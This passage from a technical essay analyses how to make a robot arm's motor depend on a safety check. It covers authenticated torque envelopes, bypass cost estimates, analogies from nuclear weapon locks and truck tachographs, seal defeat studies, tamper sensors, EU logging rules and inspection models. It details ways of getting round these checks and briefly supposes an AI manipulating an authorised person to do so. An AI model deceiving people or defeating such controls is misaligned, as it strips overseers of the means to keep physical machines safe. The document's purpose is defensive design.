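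The certificate now has to prove that every motion the envelope allows is safe, not just the planned one, because the controller may produce any of them. For the outstretched arm, the checker could keep the hand below 1 metre per second by limiting the shoulder to 1 radian per second and the elbow to 1.33. This slows the arm more than necessary, because the elbow has to stay within its limit even when the shoulder is still. The checker can reduce this loss by adjusting the split between the two joints in each new set of envelopes.

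Each envelope needs a message authentication code, so that a compromised controller can pass it on but not alter it. A counter, as suggested for signed trajectories, would prevent replay, but an adversary could still hold back a new envelope and deliver it late, after a person has approached. The driver can prevent both by regularly sending the checker a random number, which the checker must include in the next envelope. The driver then counts that envelope's lifetime from when it sent the number. The envelope would take 16 bytes: two each for the joint's identifier, torque, speed and lifetime, and eight for the random number. At that length, the driver could verify it with Chaskey in about a microsecond.

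A short envelope lifetime limits how far the arm can move after the checker stops renewing the envelope. Suppose the checker verifies a proof for each plan but renews the envelope every 10 milliseconds, as long as the data about the person are fresh. If an envelope lasts 25 milliseconds and the forearm moves at 1 metre per second, the forearm can travel up to 2.5 centimetres before the driver acts. ABB's drive takes another 2 to 30 milliseconds to cut torque, so the forearm can travel up to 3 centimetres further before the arm begins to coast.

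If the lifetime is too short, lost messages will stop the arm unnecessarily. An envelope of 25 milliseconds tolerates one missed renewal but not two. If one renewal in 1,000 goes missing, independently of the others, two in a row will be lost about three times in an eight-hour shift, stopping the arm each time. A lifetime of 35 milliseconds tolerates two missed renewals and reduces the rate to about one stop in 350 shifts, but it adds one centimetre of travel. Real losses often come in bursts, so the improvement would be smaller. A busy computer can also send renewals late. In *Compute Regeneration*, commands from the main computer could start more than 5 milliseconds off schedule when AI programs were running in a low-power mode, which is another reason to give the checker its own processor.

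Robot software already uses permissions that expire. In *DynaHarness* (2026), a robot's command stays in force only while it has budget left, its lease is valid and a safety check running 50 times a second passes. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) ties each lease to one agent, task and set of objects, and cancels it when the task changes or somebody revokes the approval. For the elbow, fitting a heavier gripper should likewise cancel any active envelope.

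Some drivers have timeouts too. AGILOped's motors stop if they lose their connection for more than 100 milliseconds, and mjbots' *New "hold position" watchdog timeout mode for moteus* describes a driver that leaves normal operation if a command arrives late. These timeouts guard against broken cables and crashed programs. A foreign controller can satisfy them by sending commands regularly, but it could not renew an authenticated envelope without the key.

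### What a bypass has to reach

In the invented figures used earlier, connecting another computer to the controller cost 1 and sending the driver a torque command cost 3. Neither attack bypasses the check now, because the driver will not exceed the envelope no matter who sends the command. An adversary can still connect a foreign drive to the motor's wires for 6, feed switching signals to the power stage for 9, or disable the driver's enforcement for 20. The adversary can also attack the upstream checker.

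If the checker runs on a networked computer and takes an effort of only 2 to subvert, the split design also takes 2 to bypass. A complete check in the controller firmware takes 3, even though the split design enforces limits closer to the motor. The designer has to trust the checker's program, its key, the sensors that report the person's position and the calculation that turns a proof into limits. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes signed missions for robots, warns that a signature does not prove a mission is safe or prevent misuse of a policy that is too broad. Similarly, a correctly authenticated envelope that allows full torque for an hour would not protect the elbow.

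Fixed maximum values in the driver, which no envelope may exceed, limit the damage a subverted checker can cause. But the torque limit must be high enough for the heaviest legitimate lift, and that much torque can still injure someone.

The key is a weak point because a message authentication code needs the same secret at both ends. Someone who extracts the key from one driver can forge envelopes for every driver that shares it, so each driver should have its own key. The two devices could also use public-key methods to agree on a new key each time the robot starts. Oryx Embedded measured 28 milliseconds for one such calculation, which is too slow for every command but hardly noticeable at start-up.

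The limits are also only as secure as the driver's firmware. Engineers program Lombardi and Poli's board through a debug connector, and anyone who can load a different program through it can remove the limits. Secure boot and a locked debug connector would prevent this. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) shows how to prove small microcontroller programs correct, with 35 to 313 lines of proof for each test program, but its execution times on real hardware are still unmeasured.

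A separate monitoring circuit would keep working after an attacker had replaced the driver's program. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) designs monitors that chip makers can build beside the processor to check timing rules at full speed. Engineers can change the rules after installation, for example when a robot gets a new tool, but an attacker could try to change them too. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes hardware barriers between an AI's decisions and local safety functions, but has no prototype yet. For the elbow, a monitor would need its own current sensors and control over the gate drivers' power. Otherwise, an altered program could feed it false readings or ignore its fault signals.

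A check in the driver does not protect the connections between the driver and the motor. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that in general, interference at the actuator can override valid commands from higher layers. An attacker can also replace the driver itself, because an ordinary motor has no mechanism for identifying the drive connected to it. The forum reply about motor control without an angle sensor implies that the replacement may not even need the original sensor.

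Replacing the elbow's drive gives an adversary control of only the elbow. To control every joint of a seven-jointed arm, the adversary would have to replace seven drives, for a total of 42 in the invented figures. If the check were in the planning software, connecting one cable to the controller would be enough to move the whole arm, for a total of 1. The difference matters most for tasks that need coordinated movement, such as using a tool, but a single joint at full torque can still hurt somebody.

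### A separate driver or one inside the motor

When the driver is a separate box, the three motor wires run through a cable that a technician can unplug. Lombardi and Poli report a trend towards compact drivers mounted directly on the motor, which save cabling and reduce electrical interference. If the manufacturer seals the driver inside the motor's housing, as in AGILOped's actuators, only the power and data connections remain outside. Neither gives access to the windings, so anyone connecting another driver has to open the housing and may damage the motor or its angle sensor.

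Replacing the whole unit is then the easier bypass. Suppose we rate the difficulty of opening the housing at 15 and of fitting a complete unit without a check at 8. Sealing the driver inside raises the difficulty of the easiest bypass from 6 to 8. But if the manufacturer sells the same unit without a check for other machines, with matching bolts and plugs, the difficulty of the swap might be only 4, and the sealed design would be easier to bypass than the separate one.

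Maintenance makes the swap more likely. A workshop with separate drivers can replace a failed driver and keep the motor, whereas a sealed unit with a failed transistor usually has to be replaced whole. Workshops that need to avoid long stoppages will keep spare drivers, and their technicians will be used to fitting them. Heat causes more failures. In Lombardi and Poli's test without a fan, the hottest transistor reached 113 °C in a room at about 25 °C, and a driver inside the housing is also heated by the motor.

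A sealed unit therefore suits a manufacturer that controls the supply of compatible units and can keep versions without the check off the market. If the unit is a standard part, the sealed housing mainly protects against someone who has only a few minutes and no spare unit.

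## Making the motor depend on the check

The simplest way to make the elbow motor depend on a proof check is to put a relay in the motor cable that stays open until the check accepts a command. But anyone who can reach both sides of the relay can bypass it with a wire. A stronger method is to design the parts beyond the check so that they can't work without something only the check supplies.

A stronger method than blocking energy with the relay is to withhold information, such as a key, that a later part needs in order to work. Car immobilisers do this. Joining the ignition wires may turn the starter, but the engine computer will not run the engine until it receives a valid code from the key. A thief then has to obtain the code or replace the engine computer with one that does not require it. Similarly, an adversary facing a motor that depends on its check has to obtain the withheld information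 or replace the part that needs it, and replacing the part is usually easier.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known locks of this kind are permissive action links, devices that keep anyone without the code from arming a US nuclear weapon. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, traces the links to the early 1960s, when the United States was stationing weapons on allies' territory and wanted to keep control of them.

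The first locks were attached to the weapon's electrical circuitry. Designers soon realised that someone could wire around them fairly easily, so they buried later locks deep inside the weapon. They also gave up trying to build an indestructible lock and instead made tampering disable the weapon, which would then have to go back to the factory. According to Elliott, recent weapons also have a tamper-resistant skin around the lock, and piercing it may disable the weapon. Outside writers have guessed that some locks withhold information as well as blocking energy, but the details are secret.

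A lock also works only if its operator wants it to. Elliott recounts that Strategic Air Command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, so that the locks would not slow a launch, and did not activate them until 1977. The Air Force denied in 2014 that it had ever used such a code. If the story is true, the command acted much like a factory manager who tolerates bypassed machine guards. A workshop could likewise leave a robot's pairing password at the factory default.

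### A decision at the last protected link

Other devices keep nuclear weapons safe in a crash or fire, when burning cables can touch and damaged electronics can send power to the wrong places. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) describes the approach of Sandia National Laboratories, which designs many of the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. Sandia's engineers considered it impractical to isolate the arming lines from every source of electricity in an accident, so they required a signal that an accident was very unlikely to produce.

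This unique signal is a sequence of 24 events, each of which is one of two types. The operator's input device sends them one at a time to a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that keeps energy away from the detonation system. The strong link compares each event with a stored pattern, typically cut into steel teeth. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a single wrong event locks it in the safe position.

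A source that chose events at random would have one chance in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, of opening the switch. Mueller and colleagues do not rely on this figure, because damaged equipment does not behave randomly and a shorted wire might send the same event repeatedly. They therefore choose patterns that damaged equipment is less likely to produce than a random source.

As a result, engineers do not have to predict how every cable and computer between the input device and the strong link would behave in a fire. That equipment must carry only one event at a time, treat all events alike and store no copy of the pattern. If a computer stored the whole pattern, a single fault might release it.

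In the elbow's split design with expiring envelopes, the controller is also an untrusted channel between the upstream checker and the motor driver. The ban on stored patterns applies here too, because a controller that held the checker's key could produce valid envelopes by itself. The steady 24 V signal of safe torque off would fail Sandia's test because a stray contact with another wire could supply it.

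But the unique signal protects against accidents and offers little security against people. Mueller and colleagues note that the pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, so anyone who knows it could send it. To stop a person, the signal must depend on a secret and change every time. The elbow's envelopes meet both requirements because each carries an authentication code and a fresh random number from the driver.

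### Why a motor is harder to lock

Nuclear locks also benefit from the scarcity of the weapons they protect. Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* (2013) describes workers assembling strong links by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. One design had 250 pieces, and the factory had just finished its 1,000th strong link for a warhead in production since 2006. The weapons are under guard, and nobody can buy a replacement for one that has disabled itself.

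An owner whose robot motor disabled itself could order another. AGILOped's actuators cost 545 dollars each, and at that price seven new joints would cost 3,815 dollars. A self-destructing motor would therefore do little to deter its owner, although a false alarm would still be expensive.

An ordinary motor also has no secret to withhold. The voltage across one of its windings is roughly

v = R i + L di/dt + e

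where i is the current, R the winding's resistance, L its inductance and e the voltage that the turning rotor generates. A drive can find R and L through the wires that power the motor, and many standard drives do so automatically during installation. It can then calculate e, which reveals the rotor's angle.

Suppose the manufacturer encrypts the elbow's angle sensor so that only the original driver can read it. A foreign drive could still estimate the angle from e, though poorly near standstill, where e almost disappears. The arm might jerk as it starts and have trouble holding a load still. But if the estimate is wrong by an electrical angle δ, the torque falls only to

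τ = τ₀ cos δ

where τ₀ is the torque with the correct angle. An error of 20 degrees leaves 94% of the torque, and an error of 60 degrees leaves half. Encrypting the sensor would protect tasks that need precision, such as fitting a connector, but it would not stop the arm from hitting someone.

A secret alignment between the sensor and the rotor would be no better. An attacker who tries 12 evenly spaced angles will come within 15 degrees of the right one and get about 97% of the torque. A cryptographic key doesn't have this problem, because a nearly correct key is as useless as a random one. To use a key, though, the motor needs electronics that don't work without it.

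The manufacturer could put the power stage inside the motor's housing and have it switch only under an authenticated envelope. An adversary could then extract the key at a cost K, get an authorised person to pair a foreign driver with the unit at A, open the housing and reach the windings at W, or fit a unit without a check at U. The cost of driving the joint with unchecked equipment becomes

S = min(K, A, W, U)

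With the earlier invented figures of W = 15 and U = 8, and with K = 40 and A = 10, S is 8, and a stronger key would not raise it. Suppose the manufacturer then removes compatible unchecked units from the market, raising U to 50. S rises only to 10, because corrupting or deceiving an authorised person is now the cheapest bypass. An AI that works through people would target the same person.

### Pairing in truck tachographs

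European trucks have used pairing on a large scale since 2006 in their tachographs, which record when and how fast a truck drives so that inspectors can enforce limits on drivers' hours. A motion sensor at the gearbox sends signals along a cable to a recorder in the cab. Earlier electronic versions sent plain pulses, and a driver could make a moving truck appear parked by interrupting them.

The digital tachograph, compulsory in new trucks since May 2006, encrypts this link. *Road vehicles — Tachograph systems — Part 3*, the international standard for the connection, sets out how to pair the sensor with the recorder. An approved workshop starts the pairing with a special card. The master key is split between the recorder and the card, so neither can pair a sensor alone. The sensor sends its serial number and a pairing key, both encrypted. The recorder decrypts the pairing key with the combined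 master key, then uses the pairing key to send the sensor a session key that protects their later messages.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) makes pairing an automatic part of calibration. It also requires the sensor to store the date and the recorder's serial number for both its first and current pairings. An inspector can use these records to find out whether somebody has moved the sensor to another recorder.

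Pairing protects the sensor's messages but not its measurements. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) describes drivers falsifying the signal with magnets and other devices, some sold for the purpose. A nearby magnet may make the sensor misread the gearbox and then correctly encrypt the wrong reading. Police organisations estimated that such methods made up about 30% of tachograph offences, but the Commission had no firm data.

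A robot's sensors have the same limitation. A signature on a lidar reading shows which sensor produced it, but not whether someone had turned the sensor towards a wall. If the elbow's certificates rely on a sensor that detects people, it may be easier for an adversary to give the sensor misleading input than to break its key.

Much tachograph fraud involves no electronics. In 1,060 convictions from before the digital system, about 70% of the offences exploited weak procedures, such as two drivers swapping trucks halfway through a journey. *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* warned in 1998 that the planned system would be extremely vulnerable to forged cards and system-level manipulation. By 2011, police organisations attributed around 40% of tachograph fraud to drivers' cards. Drivers could borrow a colleague's card, or report their own lost and get a second, so they did not need to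 forge one.

Workshops were another weak point, because the system accepts whoever holds a workshop card. When the digital system began, the authorities chose workshops that had serviced the old tachographs and tried to exclude the estimated 30% with a history of fraud. Inspectors still doubted some of the rest, especially those owned by transport companies. An owner who employs the technician and holds the pairing tool can approve whatever part the technician fits. Workshop cards at least expire after a year, and a robot manufacturer could put a similar limit on its technicians' pairing tools.

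It is hard to tell how common manipulation is. In one week of February 2021, police checked 240,924 trucks and 88,505 buses and found 796 manipulated digital tachographs, or about one per 414 vehicles, according to ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021). The true rate could be much higher, because roadside checks miss well-hidden devices, but officers may also have raised the count by stopping vehicles that looked suspicious. In Britain, police organisations reported fraud or manipulation in 10% to 20% of checks in the years before 2011. These figures are too uneven to show how much pairing has helped.

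### What the newer tachographs changed

The next generation, the smart tachograph, adds satellite positioning as a second source of information about the truck's movement. According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023), new trucks have had this since June 2019. If the gearbox sensor shows no movement while the satellite position changes, the recorder registers a motion conflict. Version 2, compulsory in new trucks since August 2023, can also verify that the satellite signal is authentic. The authentication service was not ready in time, so the first units needed a later workshop visit to use it.

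Inspectors can read warnings from a passing truck by radio, including motion conflicts, sensor faults and attempted security breaches from the previous ten days. The warnings only help them decide which trucks to stop. Member states had to equip their inspectors with readers by August 2024, but trans.info's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* (2024) reported that some were late. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* describes joint operations in which inspectors used the readers and still found manipulated tachographs.

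The new design makes a false reading easier to detect but does not prevent it. In a French case reported by trans.info, a driver admitted using a remote control to interfere with the tachograph, and inspectors established that the truck had actually travelled 634 kilometres. Drivers still use magnets, too. Newpost.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026) reports that Greek police arrested a truck driver in November for using one. The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reports that Spanish police arrested two drivers the same month after a roadside inspection.

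Some of this may involve old equipment. Trucks in international transport had to replace first-version smart tachographs by 18 August 2025, according to EU Reporter, and older types by the end of 2024. Trucks that stay within one country did not have to. Vans over 2.5 tonnes on international journeys had to fit version 2 only from July 2026. The Commission had already warned in 2011 that the original encryption was ageing. A key stored in a robot's motor would age too, and no law would require the owner to replace the motor.

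A truck can also move without a working tachograph. The pairing works together with police checks, approved workshops and separate security certification for the sensor. ENISA's *Digital Tachograph Motion Sensor PP Clarifications* (2025) explains the sensor's certification requirements. A robot in a private workshop may go for years without an inspection, so stopping a bypass there would require a motor that cannot turn without the check.

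### The cost to legitimate repair

If each motor works only with the driver paired to it, a workshop replacing a burnt-out driver needs a compatible part and somebody authorised to pair it. A working driver from a scrapped robot may be useless, and if the manufacturer closes down or switches off its pairing server, a minor fault could leave the whole machine permanently unusable.

These delays also give honest owners a reason to want a bypass. Suppose that waiting for an authorised technician idles one worker for two eight-hour shifts, at 30 dollars an hour. Each repair then costs an extra 480 dollars, and two repairs cost more than the 750 dollars that diesel owners paid on average for an imitation tuner. In the earlier condition for when a bypass pays, this cost joins the cost of mistaken refusals:

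B + H + R > p + E

where R is the extra cost of repair over the period the owner considers. Pairing raises the price of a bypass, p, but if it raises R by more, it makes a bypass more attractive.

Legislators have begun to restrict the practice, which they call parts pairing. In 2024, Oregon became the first US state to ban manufacturers from using it to block replacement parts in consumer electronics, reduce a device's performance or show misleading warnings. The ban covers parts the manufacturer has not approved and applies to products first sold in 2025 or later. Restrictions in Colorado and Washington took effect in January 2026.

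EU member states had to apply a directive on the repair of goods from 31 July 2026. It forbids manufacturers from impeding repair through contracts, hardware or software unless they have "legitimate and objective" reasons. They also may not obstruct the use of compatible or second-hand parts that meet safety and other legal requirements. The directive protects consumers, and this prohibition covers only listed products, including washing machines, phones and electric bicycle batteries. Robot arms are not on the list.

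An industrial arm would therefore fall outside both Oregon's ban and the European directive, but a household robot sold in Oregon might well count as consumer electronics. Its manufacturer could then be breaking the law by pairing its motors, even for safety. If European legislators added robots to the directive's list, a manufacturer could at least argue that a safety check is a legitimate reason for pairing.

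Supporters of these laws argue that pairing lets manufacturers overcharge for parts, shuts out independent repairers and causes working equipment to be scrapped. The US Federal Trade Commission told Congress in 2021 that it had found little evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions. Apple told Oregon's legislators in 2024 that banning pairing would harm security, safety and privacy by forcing devices to accept parts of unknown origin.

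The safety argument for pairing parts is stronger for a robot's motor driver than for a phone's screen, because fitting a driver without the check removes the protection altogether. The argument does not extend to the rest of the robot, since locking the battery, covers or gripper would raise repair costs without making the check harder to bypass. Repairers have good reason to suspect a manufacturer that pairs every part and says it is for safety.

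A manufacturer could reduce the conflict by letting the motor accept any driver that proves it contains an approved check, rather than only one particular driver. An independent body could certify drivers from several makers, and any repairer could then fit one without the manufacturer's permission. However, security would then depend on every certified maker, since a key stolen from any of them could make a driver without the check look genuine. Oregon's ban might still apply, because an uncertified driver would not work.

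### When dependence works

| Case | Are the parts scarce? | Can it work without the secret? | Is an unchecked substitute on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapon | Yes, and under guard | Not by design | No |
| Truck with a tachograph | No | Yes, the truck still drives | Yes, but illegal to use where the law requires a tachograph |
| Ordinary robot motor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Motor with a locked power stage inside | Sometimes | Only if someone opens the housing | Depends on the market |

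Making the motor depend on the check protects a robot joint when the joint's parts are scarce, the actuator cannot run without the secret, and nobody sells an unchecked actuator that would fit. The second condition is an engineering problem that a locked power stage largely solves. The other two depend on the market, which a manufacturer controls much less. A manufacturer can stop selling unchecked versions of its own actuator, but a competitor may sell one with the same torque and similar mountings.

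Very compact or powerful actuators made by a single firm come closest to meeting all three conditions. For an arm built from catalogue parts, pairing cannot raise the cost of a bypass above the price of the most similar actuator that runs without the check, plus the labour to fit it, however strong the key is. A designer can use that sum to estimate the benefit of pairing.

Even there, pairing can hinder a technician on a short visit, as a sealed housing does. But an owner with a free weekend could fit unchecked units, or sell the arm and buy one built without a check.

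## What seals and tamper sensors can and cannot do

If an owner can fit an unchecked drive over a weekend, a designer may settle for detecting the bypass or making the machine react to it. Seals and software logs leave evidence of interference, while sensors can make a device erase its keys. These measures work only if the bypass disturbs something they cover. A sticker across the housing of the elbow motor's drive will stay intact if the owner unplugs the motor cable and connects it to another drive.

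### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard from 2019, sets requirements for devices that hold cryptographic keys. It takes most of them from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which has four levels of physical protection. The table simplifies these levels and applies them to the elbow's driver.

| Level | Physical requirement | On the elbow's driver |
|---|---|---|
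| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | A plain cover |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show interference, or locks that resist picking | A seal across the seam of the housing |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of the keys when someone opens a removable cover | Hard resin over the circuit and a switch under the cover |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys | A sensing mesh on every side of the circuit board |

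A certificate covers only what is inside a boundary that the manufacturer defines. If the boundary is the driver's circuit board, even level 4 does not protect the three wires from the board to the motor.

Level 4 is also rare. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) found only four devices with that rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them. But in 2001, researchers extracted a key from an older IBM module through its software commands, without opening the enclosure.

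### Seals

A seal, unlike a lock, doesn't have to keep anyone out. Common types are adhesive tape, plastic straps, wire loops and metal bolts, often with a serial number.

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the largest published series of tests on seals. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia (1996) examined 94 kinds of seal, most of them widely used by industry and the US government. They demonstrated 132 attacks, all using tools and supplies available to the public. An attack counted as a success only if it left no evidence that the seal's usual inspection procedure would detect.

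All 94 seals failed. One practised person needed 4.3 minutes on average, with a range from 3 seconds to 125 minutes. An attack cost 56 dollars on average, and a second attack on the same kind of seal cost much less because the tools were reusable.

Expensive seals took hardly longer to defeat than cheap ones. The correlation between price and defeat time was 0.08, and each extra dollar added less than a second. A robot maker who replaced a one-dollar seal with a 20-dollar seal would, on average, delay an intruder by less than 20 seconds.

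In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002), Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco reported 289 attacks on 198 seals and again defeated every seal quickly. Johnston's *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) reported that the team had by then demonstrated 393 attacks on 244 seals, about 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards. Price was still a poor guide to how long a seal took to defeat.

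These times exclude practice, which often took far longer than the attack. A technician with one chance at an unfamiliar seal would do worse than the Los Alamos team, but an owner could buy the same seals and practise for as long as necessary. Half of the team's successful attacks each took no more than 12 minutes to think of.

The team also found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to about 60% of its attacks. These often changed how people install and inspect a seal rather than the seal itself, but Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never adopt them. A robot maker should therefore spend less on the seal and more on a written inspection procedure. The elbow also needs seals at both ends of the motor cable and on the driver's housing.

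### Switches, meshes and radio waves

An enclosure switch changes an electrical signal when someone removes a cover. It is cheap and reacts immediately, but it misses any entry that leaves the cover in place. Machine guards have similar switches, and the German surveys found that workers often defeat them.

A sensing cover surrounds the device with a fine mesh of conductors. A circuit inside measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or pierces the mesh. The circuit needs a battery, or an intruder could wait until the robot was switched off.

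A related design needs no battery. Small variations in manufacturing give each mesh a slightly different electrical fingerprint, known as a physically unclonable function (PUF), and the device calculates its secret key from that fingerprint every time it starts. Piercing the cover changes the fingerprint, so the device can no longer calculate the right key. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes such covers, made from ordinary flexible circuit boards and intended to give protection comparable to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the standard's previous version. It reports measurements from 115 covers, as well as physical attacks and environmental tests.

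Petrie and Aarne point out that reading such a fingerprint may take seconds, but a running device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds. A device that stays on all day would therefore also need active sensing.

Radio sensing can protect a whole cabinet with only a few parts. Antennas inside a metal case send and receive a signal, and a foreign object changes how the waves travel between them. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested this by pushing needles into server cases. Under ideal conditions, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. Over 10 days in a running server, with its fans and changing temperatures, the system reliably detected a needle 1 millimetre thick once it was 40 millimetres inside. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes.

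The plug and cable of a foreign drive are much bigger than a needle, so the method is probably sensitive enough for a robot's control cabinet. False alarms are a bigger problem, especially inside an arm, where cables shift every time a joint bends.

Even a sensitive tamper sensor is little use if it protects the wrong area. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two card payment terminals common in Britain. Both had passed security evaluations and had sensors to protect their stored keys, but the team could still record card details and PINs from a connection the sensors did not protect.

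### Software logs and the EU Machinery Regulation

A log can record interventions that leave no physical mark, such as new firmware, a changed torque limit or a login with the service password. But whoever controls the software that writes the log can falsify it. To make this harder, the device can keep the log in protected memory, include a cryptographic digest of the previous entry in each new one, and regularly send copies to another computer. Changing or deleting an old entry would then break the chain of digests, and the log would no longer match the copies. A log still cannot record an alteration that the software cannot detect.

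Such records will be compulsory in the European Union from 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, begins to apply. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. Section 1.2.1 requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, available for five years after each upload.

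Machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which would include many robots that learn, must also keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year. If this requirement covered every decision of the elbow's proof check, 250 eight-hour shifts would produce 72 million entries. At 100 bytes each, they would take up 7.2 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive memory card.

The duty is narrower for hardware, covering only components that transmit signals or data and are relevant to accessing safety-critical software. The service port on the elbow's controller would qualify, but the wires between driver and motor probably would not. A manufacturer could therefore comply and still sell a robot that keeps no record of a foreign drive being connected.

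These sections also don't require anyone to read the records routinely. The five-year log is kept only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, which may come years after a bypass.

A planned standard, EN 50742, is meant to show manufacturers how to meet these requirements. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, it was still a final draft awaiting the result of a vote in October 2026. The draft requires logs to be legible, and any binary format to be documented well enough for outsiders to convert it. If digital recording is not reasonably possible, the machine must provide physical evidence, such as a broken seal. In that case, a numbered seal on the elbow's motor connector might satisfy the standard.

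EN 50742 also grades safety functions by how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker might be and how much time the attacker would have. This helps in deciding where to place the check, since an owner has far more time to bypass it than a visiting technician. But Stein and Sonnenburg (2025), in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, write that the standard should suit everything from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools, so it is unlikely to prescribe a particular enclosure for a robot's motor driver.

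Manufacturers have asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) proposed moving the cybersecurity requirements to 11 December 2027, the date for a related law, because the standards would arrive too late. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay. It argued that companies that had so far ignored the coming rules would not use the extra time either, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. A Northern Ireland Assembly document of 31 July 2026, which takes account of a later amendment to the regulation, still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

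### Evidence needs an inspector

Seals depend on record-keeping that busy people can neglect. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, studied the seals on New Jersey's voting machines. Poll workers were supposed to copy each seal's serial number onto a report, but in dozens of reports they had forgotten about half the time, according to CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, a post on the university's technology policy blog. Without that number, nobody can later tell the original seal from a new one of the same type.

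In 2008, after Appel reported to a court on how easily someone could tamper with New Jersey's voting machines, the state added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a security screw cap. Johnston and Garcia had already found these types of seal easy to defeat, according to CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*. The abstract of Appel's resulting paper, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011), says that the effectiveness of seals depends heavily on how people apply and inspect them. Appel concluded that New Jersey's procedures had not been effective at all.

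Even experts find inspection difficult. CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* quotes Avi Rubin, a computer security specialist who experimented with the tape used on voting machines. With great effort, he could tell which tape had been lifted, but he did not see election judges take that much care. In *Determining the efficacy of visual inspections at detecting non-biosecurity-compliant goods* (2024), 11 trained inspectors looked for marks on model fruit and mostly missed the small, faint ones.

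The chance that an inspection detects a bypass therefore matters as much as how often inspections take place. Let T be the number of days between inspections and p the probability that one inspection detects the bypass. If the bypass is equally likely to begin at any time between two inspections, the first inspection comes T/2 days later on average. If the inspections are independent, it takes 1/p of them on average to detect the bypass, and each one after the first adds T days. The mean undetected time is

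T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With monthly inspections (T = 30) and p = 0.5, the bypass lasts 45 days on average. In that time, the elbow would carry out about 13 million unchecked commands if it worked one eight-hour shift a day. Inspecting every 15 days would reduce the mean to 22.5 days. Keeping the monthly schedule but raising p to 0.9 would reduce it to about 18 days, so improving each inspection can shorten the bypass more than inspecting twice as often.

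The assumption of independence is optimistic. Suppose half of all bypasses leave the seal missing and half leave it well replaced, and an inspector always notices the first kind but never the second. The average p is still 0.5, but the first kind lasts 15 days on average and the second is never found. A different inspector, or one who sometimes takes the housing apart, might find the second kind. *Summary of Common Security Mistakes* (Johnston and Warner, 2011) lists failing to take apart and inspect enough voting machines as a common mistake.

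Fixed dates also let an owner remove the bypass the day before an inspection and refit it the day after. Surprise inspections prevent this. If they come at random, once every 30 days on average, a bypass that stays in place lasts an average of T/p days, or 60 days in the example. That is 15 days longer than with fixed dates, because a bypass is more likely to begin in a long gap between inspections than in a short one. The extra time is well worth accepting if the owner prepares for inspections.

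Choosing who should inspect the seals is harder for a robot than for a voting machine. Appel (2011), in *Why seals can't secure elections*, argues that election officials should publish their seal procedures and let the parties' witnesses train to detect tampering with those seals. Rival parties have a reason to look closely, but in a private workshop, the only people who see the seals every day may work for the owner who broke them, so an insurer or the manufacturer would have to send an inspector.

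### Remote reporting and silence

A robot can report far more often than an inspector can visit. Suppose the elbow's driver sends the manufacturer a signed message every hour confirming that its sensors have detected no tampering. As in attestation, each message includes a fresh number from the manufacturer to prevent replay.

An intruder who destroys the driver or cuts its network connection prevents it from sending an alarm. The system therefore works only if the manufacturer treats a missing message as an alarm. If reports are due every h hours and the alarm goes off after m missing reports, an interruption goes unnoticed for

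h(m − 1/2)

hours on average. With h = 1 and m = 3, that is two and a half hours, compared with 45 days for the monthly inspection.

Waiting for three missing reports before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If 1% of messages go missing independently, a fleet of 1,000 robots working round the clock will produce about nine false alarms a year. In practice, a network failure would block reports from all the robots in a factory at once, and many workshops switch their robots off at night. A robot could announce that it is about to shut down, but the owner could then tamper with it overnight without the missing reports raising an alarm. Battery-powered sensors would have to monitor the robot while it was off and report when it restarted.

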